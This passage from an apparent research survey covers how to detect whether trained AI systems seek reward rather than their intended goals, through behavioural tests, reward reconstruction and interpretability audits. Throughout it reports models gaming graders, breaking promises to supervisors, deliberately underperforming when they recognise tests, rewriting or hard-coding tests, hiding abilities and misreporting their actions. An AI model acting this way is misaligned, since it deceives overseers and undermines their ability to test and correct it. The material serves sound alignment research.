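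The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The pattern also held in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in starting skills, learning speeds and similarity to one another.

This supports Turner's earlier concession that a broad curriculum might reinforce thinking about reward in many tasks, but each specific habit in only a few. He added that training would select just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

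The result depends heavily on the assumptions about transfer and initial advantage. Many ordinary skills, such as arithmetic and careful reading, also transfer between tasks. If they transfer as well as reward-seeking does, adding environments no longer favours reward-seeking as much. The toy model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that the benefits of transfer add up. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring these quantities in language models, which would show whether the predicted boundary exists there.

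Deliberately wrong rewards could give reasoning about the grader its initial advantage, since that reasoning helps most where the reward differs from the apparent task. Using the same distortion throughout training may mainly teach the model a narrow habit of exploiting it. If many environments have different flaws, no single habit works in all of them, and a model that works out what each grader rewards has a much greater advantage.

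## Which behavioural tests can show what objective was learned?

A developer can test which goal training has produced in three steps:

1. List the goals that would have earned about the same reward in training.
2. Build situations in which these goals recommend different actions.
3. Compare what the system does with what each goal predicts.

Langosco and colleagues followed these steps when they moved the coin in CoinRun and then made the wall permeable. A test can only identify goals on the list, because a goal that nobody thought of has no prediction to compare with the results. A result that matches none of the predictions can at least show that the list is incomplete.

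### Testing an agent trained with a novelty bonus

Suppose an agent learned to escape from mazes with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and a bonus for each new room, and the developer later removed the bonus. At least three goals could fit its training record: reaching the exit, with exploration only as a way to find it; seeing new things; or keeping the episode going, like the car that learned to avoid the flag because reaching it would have ended its rewards.

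The developer now offers it a series of choices in which entering a room closes off the alternative.

| Choice | If it wants the exit | If it wants new things | If it wants to keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exit, or a new empty room | Exit | New room | New room |
| The exit, or a familiar empty room | Exit | No preference | Familiar room |
| A new room or a familiar one, with the exit out of sight | New room | New room | No preference |

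In the top row, the agent chooses between finishing a task and seeing something new but useless. The middle row distinguishes a preference for novelty from a reluctance to finish, and the bottom row checks that the agent can still explore. The agent must also have no reason to expect the new room to be useful. If new rooms sometimes contained a reward during training, even an agent with no preference for novelty might sensibly look inside. The developer should also swap the sides at random and give the same choices to an agent trained without the bonus, to see whether the bonus caused the preference.

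A real agent may have a mixture of these goals. To measure how much it values novelty, the developer can let it visit the new room before returning to the exit, and vary the length of the detour. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 10-step detour reduces the value of the exit from 1 to 0.90, and a 20-step detour reduces it to 0.82. If the agent takes the shorter detour but not the longer one, it values a new room at roughly 0.10 to 0.18, assuming it plans well.

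Candidate objectives are harder to tell apart in a language model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that developers will probably notice misbehaviour from models whose objective is reward, reinforcement or deployment, but may not be able to distinguish these models from schemers that act the same way.

### A number and a hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, published in 2026, describes a very small test of whether a model follows its instructions or the reward. The prompt asks for an odd or even number, and a separate field hints that the other kind will earn the reward. In a similar example from Apollo Research, the user asked for an odd number, stray metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers call the share of answers that follow the hint the *gaming rate*.

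The researchers compared three versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, varying the wording of the instructions. Two were checkpoints (copies saved during training) from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve the model's abilities. Neither had received safety training. The third was the released o3, which had received it. The late checkpoint gamed more often than either of the others under every wording.

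| Change to the prompt | What the late checkpoint did |
|---|---|
| The field has a negative name, such as "cost" or "loss" | Did not follow the hint |
| The field is called "score" or "grade" | Followed the hint more than earlier checkpoints did |
| The hint is in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to read | Decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it |
| The prompt says that following the hint is misaligned and unwanted | Still followed it in some attempts |
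| The prompt says that a check on the answer is almost certain | Still followed it in some attempts |
| The prompt says that a human will read the reasoning behind any violation | Still followed it in some attempts, sometimes after deciding that the threat was a bluff |

The result with negative names rules out the simple explanation that the model uses any conspicuous hint it finds. The warnings are harder to interpret. The researchers point out that the model considers many readings of a prompt, so they can't assume it believed what they told it.

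Safety training reduced gaming, but it may have hidden the tendency instead of removing it. One of the researchers argues in the discussion below the post that the tendency is "definitely not completely undone", because the released o3 still hacks rewards and behaves better partly because it recognises alignment tests. When o3 declines the hint in this environment, it often reasons at length about being tested, though the researchers had not yet checked whether this reasoning causes the refusal.

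A commenter suggested that the test also shows what kind of reward-seeker the late checkpoint is. A model with long-term plans would not reveal its misalignment for such a small reward, so this one is probably seeking reward only on the current task. The researcher replied that nothing in the model's training so far had penalised it for looking misaligned, and that developers seldom do drastic retraining over such behaviour. A model with long-term plans could therefore reasonably have taken the reward too. The test distinguishes following instructions from seeking reward, but it can't show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

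### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Apollo Research describes one case in which a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. A capable model may treat a hint in the prompt as a trap, so Apollo's test keeps the prompt the same and changes what the model believes.

The researchers write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that describe what different parties prefer. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy learns the reverse. Both then do ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

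gap = (rate of style f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the alternative) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader prefers the alternative).

If the first copy uses style f in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that favours users has a negative gap.

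The test documents must describe two parties whose preferences conflict. In an earlier version, they described only one party's preference, and the models assumed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. The test therefore made the model appear to care about EU law.

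To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gap favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a version that others had trained to hack rewards. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports a much smaller change for a reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5. The reward hacker's makers had already judged that it had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

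The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint of o3, before safety training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
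|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint would have looked very honest to a developer who tested it only while it believed that honesty earned reward. Without documents, it broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, which suggests that it already expected graders to reward results.

This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than a hint in a prompt provides, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. The evidence applies to the kinds of coding tasks they tried and to copies of the model that had received extra training. Like the number test, it doesn't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake.

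### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches a family of reward functions for those that fit the behaviour, so it doesn't need a short list of goals. With language models, researchers typically compare texts the model wrote before and after training, and look for a reward that ranks the later ones higher.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which they had trained to avoid toxic language. They knew the training reward, so they could check the reconstruction against it. They looked for a reward of the form

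R(o) = w · h(o) + b,

where h(o) is a list of numbers that the model uses to represent text o, and w and b are the weights to be found. A good choice gives non-toxic text a clearly higher score than toxic text. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84.15 per cent of test sentences for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger one, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the method would uncover an unknown goal. The researchers fitted the reward to sentences already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, which gave the method the distinction it was meant to find. The original training had also hardly changed the larger model's behaviour, reducing its rate of toxic text on one benchmark only from 23.65 to 22.16 per cent. The high accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from the sorted sentences.

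The study also shows the ambiguity that theory predicts. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes of the search and examined eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some mainly punished toxic text, while others mainly rewarded pleasant text. A reward that mainly punishes toxic text scores an empty answer almost as highly as a kind one.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deal with this by estimating a probability for every possible set of weights instead of choosing one. They assume that the trained model prefers its own text to the untrained model's text with probability

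P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α w·Δ)),

where Δ is the difference between the two texts' features and α is a fixed constant. Each pair of texts makes some weights more probable and others less. If the resulting distribution is still wide, many different rewards still fit.

They measured how often the average recovered reward preferred the trained model's text:

| What the model was trained to be | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
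|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| More helpful | 72.5% | 72.9% |

Some errors are unavoidable, because untrained models often write harmless text too. But when a reward gets a quarter of the pairs wrong, many other goals remain possible.

Bou and colleagues supplied the pairs in five batches. As they did so, the distribution narrowed and the reward got better at ranking pairs. In a separate comparison on toxicity with the smaller Llama model, a single round of estimation ranked pairs about as well as five rounds (76.0 per cent against 75.2) but left a much wider distribution. The benefit of the later batches was clearer when the researchers trained new models on the recovered rewards. A model trained on the reward from the first batch avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on later rewards wrote coherent text that was about as free of toxicity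 as text from a model trained on the true reward. Training on a reward recovered from too little evidence can therefore produce a model that behaves quite differently from the original.

A narrow distribution can also be wrong. The method covers only objectives that are weighted sums of fixed features, so if the model's real objective is something else, more data will narrow the distribution around the best available approximation. The method also assumes a particular relationship between reward and choice, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't confirm this assumption.

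A developer can use this uncertainty to plan further tests, by looking for inputs on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the uncertainty about an output's reward distinguished marked outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58.

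### How far is the recovered reward from the intended one?

A developer who has recovered a reward still has to compare it with the intended one. A suitable distance measure first removes differences that don't change the best policy, such as those made by doubling a reward or adding a potential-based bonus. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading because it would count those differences.

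In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. It first adjusts each reward by its average over randomly chosen states and actions to cancel any potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent up to scale and shaping, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

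EPIC doesn't take into account how the environment responds to actions. STARC, a family of distances that Skalse, Farnik and colleagues proposed in 2023, does. In one version, the developer picks any fixed reference policy, calculates its value V in each state, and replaces the reward r for each move with

c = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

This is how much better or worse the move is than following the reference policy, and a potential-based bonus cancels out of it. The developer then divides all these numbers by their overall size to remove differences of scale, and measures how far apart the two results are.

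The earlier task with states A and B shows how this works. If the reference policy always moves towards the goal and γ is 0.9, c is zero for both moves towards the goal, so only the move from B back to A is left to compare.

| Reward | V(A) | V(B) | c for moving back | After dividing by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2.7 | 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 2.7 − 3 = −0.57 | −1 |
| With the potential-based bonus | 2.7 | 2 | −1 + 0.9 × 2.7 − 2 = −0.57 | −1 |
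| With a bonus of 1 per step closer | 4.6 | 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 4.6 − 4 = 0.14 | +1 |

The reward with the potential-based bonus is at distance zero from the true reward. The reward that led to circling is as far from the true reward as possible, because it counts the only mistake in this task as an improvement.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues proved that the STARC distance limits how much true reward a developer can lose by switching to a policy that does at least as well on the recovered reward. The loss, as a fraction of the range of possible returns, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance. The guarantee holds only for the environment used to calculate the distance. In the earlier example of the red and blue rooms, the two rewards are at distance zero when both rooms are equally likely, but they are no longer equivalent once the blue room becomes more common. Neither distance can correct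 a bad reconstruction, so a small distance is reassuring only if the recovered reward accurately describes the system.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials of a conflict test and the system never chooses the unwanted goal. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

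The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When no trial fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A system that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail on nearly 10,000 of them, and showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If the 300 trials consist of 10 prompts with 30 answers each, and the system always treats a given prompt the same way, the developer has seen only 10 independent cases. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent.

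The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. If the system pursues the unwanted goal only when it can access its own training code, even a million clean trials without that access would not reveal the problem. Redwood Research adds that a model's motives may change during deployment, for instance as copies of it share memory or context, so results from a test before release may not stay accurate for long.

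The sample of behaviour is even less representative if the model recognises the test. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that obtained the answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

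### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Developers have to make decisions with evidence of this quality. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It bases this on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to produce misalignment, details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

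METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, assessed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

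Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Their reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable, unless developers also get better evidence about those models' objectives.

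## Can the learned objective be read from inside the model?

A model that recognises a test can pass it whatever its goal, so researchers also look for evidence inside the model. They study its *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network computes from an input and passes on to the next. Four methods are common:

- A **probe** is a small classifier that learns to read one fact from the activations. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recounts, Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a simple linear readout can recover the board position from a model that had learned to predict moves in the game Othello.
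- **Steering** replaces the activations a with a + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. Researchers then see how the model's behaviour changes.
- A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. It minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|, where â is its reconstruction of a, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The second term penalises using many features at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.
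- **Model diffing** compares a model before and after some training. Researchers can apply one autoencoder to both versions, or train a *crosscoder*, which learns a shared set of features from both. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also describes training an autoencoder directly on the difference between the two sets of activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to pick up the subtle changes that narrow training causes.

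A probe shows only that information is present in a network, which may never use it. Researchers have to change that information to find out whether it affects behaviour.

### A maze agent with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere in a new maze, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

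Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. They could predict its choice 82.4 per cent of the time from three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, so the choice was not just random. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

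They then looked for this goal in the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. To check whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

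Changing one of the 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent to a square the researchers chose. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. The researchers measured success by the typical probability of each move along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find.

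This agent therefore learned at least two goals, and the situation affects which one it follows. A system trained with a bonus might likewise pursue the bonus in some situations and the task in others. Mini and colleagues knew both candidate goals from the agent's behaviour before they looked inside, and they found circuits for only one.

A developer could try the same method on an agent trained with a novelty bonus by looking for channels that track unvisited rooms. Finding them wouldn't show that novelty is one of the agent's goals, because an agent whose only goal is the exit also needs to track where it has been. A better test would be to edit the channels while the exit is in view, so that the agent represents a visited room as unvisited. If the agent then abandons the exit for that room, novelty is probably a goal in itself.

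*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence that small agents playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, plan ahead internally. This finding concerns an ability rather than the agents' goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations they had never met. A single score for each object, set separately for each agent, correctly predicted in 89.73 per cent of new pairs which object the agent would choose more often, so a mixture of goals can be quite orderly. Brown and Young inferred these preferences from behaviour, so their results don't show how the network represents them.

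### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to be a kind of reward-seeker, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on artificial documents about an invented Oxford study, which said that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The researchers left out the other five, so any sign of those in its behaviour would suggest it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, as well as 47 separate habits.

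Three of the four teams found what the researchers had planted without knowing beforehand what it was. Some used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes at this task depended on access to that data. In a later version with AI agents as auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training text included the documents about the Oxford study, so it may have been mainly a complicated way to search for those documents.

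A developer who trains a model on a wrong reward also has the training data, but the data consists of tasks, answers and scores. It may not describe the motive the model ends up with.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to find the same objective without the training data. Their *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which is itself a proxy for the true description the researchers want.

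Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor using this tool found the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations linked this to known biases of reward models. The researchers had picked a layer where earlier work had found a feature for such biases. When they used a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick.

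The descriptions are also unreliable in their details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a model to score true and false descriptions of activations. The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Reconstruction rewards text that distinguishes one activation from another, and a partly false description can do that well. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims with several extensions to the method, but found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

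Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. In the test where a user asks for an odd number and a hint shows that even numbers earn reward, Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the model's information about the reward affected its answer, but the behaviour was very sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

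### How often auditors succeed

One model with one hidden objective is a narrow test of auditing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and hard-coding the expected answers to programming tests. They trained four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right.

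| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Needs access to activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplied | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

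The best tools did not use the model's internals. Steering models towards honesty made the agent's results worse, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. Other internal tools helped on some models. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. With the model that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions and missed the behaviour.

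Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When a model learned it from documents describing the behaviour, the text-continuation tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. When a model learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar divide with a method that isolates the main direction in which training changed the model's weights. The method worked well for models trained on documents but hardly helped with those trained on demonstrations. The demonstration models are probably the closer comparison for training on a wrong reward, which reinforces what a model does without giving it a description of the resulting behaviour.

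Another approach is to train the model to report what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small add-on, an adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. Researchers can attach the adapter to a new copy whose behaviour they don't know. It raised the agent's success rate on AuditBench to 59 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in that comparison and 44 per cent for the best tool that used activations. The current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0 per cent for its best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

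*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved the add-on's training by averaging the weights of pairs of models to create extra examples. On a harder task, in which the model under study has to describe its hidden behaviour when asked directly, the share of correct answers rose by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15 to 20 per cent.

### A possible early warning

All these audits look for a behaviour that is already there. Internal features might also reveal a problem that the usual tests miss. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied cases where training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

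To find out what had changed inside, the researchers

1. ran the original and retrained models on the same 44 prompts,
2. ranked the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder by how much more active they had become,
3. steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and
4. read the texts that most activated the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment.

The most important feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models, so the feature helps cause the bad behaviour.

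They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming answers that cheated on tests. This model scored 0 per cent on their main measure of misalignment, which counts malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Yet the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a comparison model trained on honest answers. In other tests, the cheating model more often pretended to have used tools it didn't have, removed safety checks, and invented facts about events after its training.

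In this case, the feature revealed a problem that one test had missed, but other behavioural tests could detect it just as early. Better evidence of an early warning comes from models trained on mixtures of good and bad answers. The feature became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the answers were bad, while misalignment appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. These were separate models, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature's activity rises before misalignment appears during a single training run. A developer would also need to know how often that activity rises in models that turn out to be harmless.

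The toxic persona feature's role is less clear in the cheating model than in the models that learned from bad advice. When Wang and colleagues searched for features linked to the cheating model's faults, they found two other features, one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in ordinary GPT-4o made it remove safety checks and invent facts more often, but did not make it pretend to have used tools. The feature can therefore cause two of the three faults, but this experiment does not show that it caused them in the cheating model.

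The feature represents a type of character, so it doesn't identify the model's objective. A model that cheats out of habit and one that cheats because it seeks reward might both activate it, even though they would behave differently once the developer fixed the tests.

### From planted objectives to unplanned ones

Researchers who plant an objective know the right answer, which makes their results easy to score but also makes the tools look more useful than they would be to a developer who doesn't know it. On AuditBench, an agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, but a developer who received the same ten guesses would have to work out which one to believe. Repeating an audit has the same drawback. If each attempt has a 15 per cent chance of finding the objective and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about an 80 per cent chance of finding it at least once, but on average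 only one or two of the ten reports would be right.

Wang and colleagues likewise knew which misbehaviour they wanted to explain. As a test, they ranked features using only the training examples, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that had increased most, so someone reading through the list might have noticed it. But the researchers had no way to check which features affect behaviour without knowing what behaviour to look for.

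Planted objectives may also be easier to detect than goals that emerge over long training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while emergent goals may be more spread out. Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar case with a starting model that already had a planted behaviour. Their add-on revealed that behaviour in 8 to 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when they planted it afterwards. In a copy of the reward-seeking model from the 2025 audit, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 preferences, including one that the model had not directly learned to act on, but never the aim of pleasing reward models. Boëlle and colleagues add that such tools remain difficult to apply to models changed by reinforcement learning, which is how a wrong reward would normally affect a model.

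Internal tools have helped researchers investigate a few problems that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable stating that it had used none. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading one. The second case is more relevant to motives, but it is one episode, and the tool is known to invent details. In both cases, the researchers started from a suspicious transcript.

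The hardest result to interpret is an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses an audit that never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58 per cent of such objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to

0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 9.5 per cent.

If it finds 22 per cent, the average across tools for the hardest models on AuditBench, the chance falls only to about 16 per cent. Nobody knows which rate to use for an unplanned objective.

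Shenoy and colleagues describe a case in which clean results would have been misleading. In an earlier audit, ten methods, some of which examined the models' internals, failed to reliably identify models that deliberately hid their abilities. But with the new add-on attached, those models reported hiding abilities in 33.0 per cent of answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that did not hide any.

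## When does an unwanted drive outlast the reward that produced it?

Audits can miss an unwanted drive, so a developer might prefer to remove the wrong reward and rely on further training to gradually eliminate the drive. How well this works depends on what the system does and what training corrects after the reward is removed.

### How an old bonus wears off

The simplest case is a learner that keeps a table with one value per state. After each visit to a state s, it moves the value part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

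V(s) ← V(s) + α · (target − V(s))

Suppose a bonus raised the value of a state by 1, and the developer then removes the bonus. With a step size α of 0.1, each later visit removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 0.9ⁿ of the increase is left after n visits. 35 per cent is left after 10 visits and 1 per cent after 44, but a state that the agent never revisits keeps the whole increase.

The agent's choices determine which values training corrects. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between a workshop worth 1 and a gallery worth 0.8, and an old novelty bonus has left its estimate of the gallery's value at 1.8. If the agent always picks the option with the higher estimate, it visits the gallery 16 times, until that estimate falls to 0.985, and then switches to the workshop and stays there. An observer would conclude that the drive to visit the gallery is gone, but the agent's estimate of the gallery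 is still 0.185 too high. If the workshop's value later drops to 0.9, the agent returns to the gallery, even though the gallery is worth only 0.8.

The effect of an outdated penalty can last even longer. If an old penalty has left the workshop's value at 0, the agent never goes in and so never discovers that the penalty has ended. An agent that instead enters the workshop at random once in every 20 choices needs about 320 choices to make the 16 visits that raise the workshop's value above the gallery's.

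Later training removes a tendency only where the agent still shows it and the training signal corrects it. An agent can still show a tendency that the signal doesn't correct, as when a model keeps flattering users while its reward measures only correctness. If flattering answers are correct as often as the others, their average advantage in GRPO is zero. Removing the bonus for such a habit stops it from growing, but the habit shrinks only if the new reward favours answers without it.

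Unlike a table, a neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so correcting a habit in one situation can weaken it in others, including some that later training never covers. Experiments are needed to measure how far the correction spreads.

A model can quickly stop acting on an unwanted tendency if doing so earns little reward, yet still have the tendency. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models learning to program could rewrite the tests that determined their reward. They often did so in roughly the first ten training steps, but their own programs failed the new tests, so the attempts earned little reward. The models then turned to solving the problems properly. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. A developer who had looked only at the middle phase might have thought that the models no longer tended to cheat.

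### Stopping too early and training too long

In the 2025 essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that continuing to train on a better reward until the old drive is gone replaces one kind of error with another. He considers brain-like systems in which one learning process learns how the world works and another adjusts the system's desires to match the reward more and more closely.

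If the second process runs too long, the desires come to match the reward's mistakes as well. For example, a system rewarded for human approval may learn to want approval it gets by threatening people. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and it leads to reward hacking. Stopping the process too early, or under-sculpting, leads to goal misgeneralisation, because the system keeps whatever desires it has picked up by then.

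These desires depend partly on the order of the system's experiences, which makes them hard to predict. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with what happens to vague concepts. A system that wants "human flourishing" may face a situation where the things it associates with flourishing conflict. People facing such a conflict consult their own feelings about right and wrong, but a system whose desires no longer update may have nothing comparable to consult.

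With an intentionally wrong reward, the dilemma of how long to train comes up twice. Training longer with a curiosity bonus makes the system want novelty more reliably. Training longer on the final reward afterwards can remove that desire, but also gives the system more time to find loopholes in the final reward.

There may be no good time to stop training. Stopping early helps if a system learns the intended goal first and the loopholes later, but Byrnes doubts that this is the usual order. "Don't get caught misleading people" may be easier to learn than "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed as a direct result of catching it. The system would then have the wrong goal from the start.

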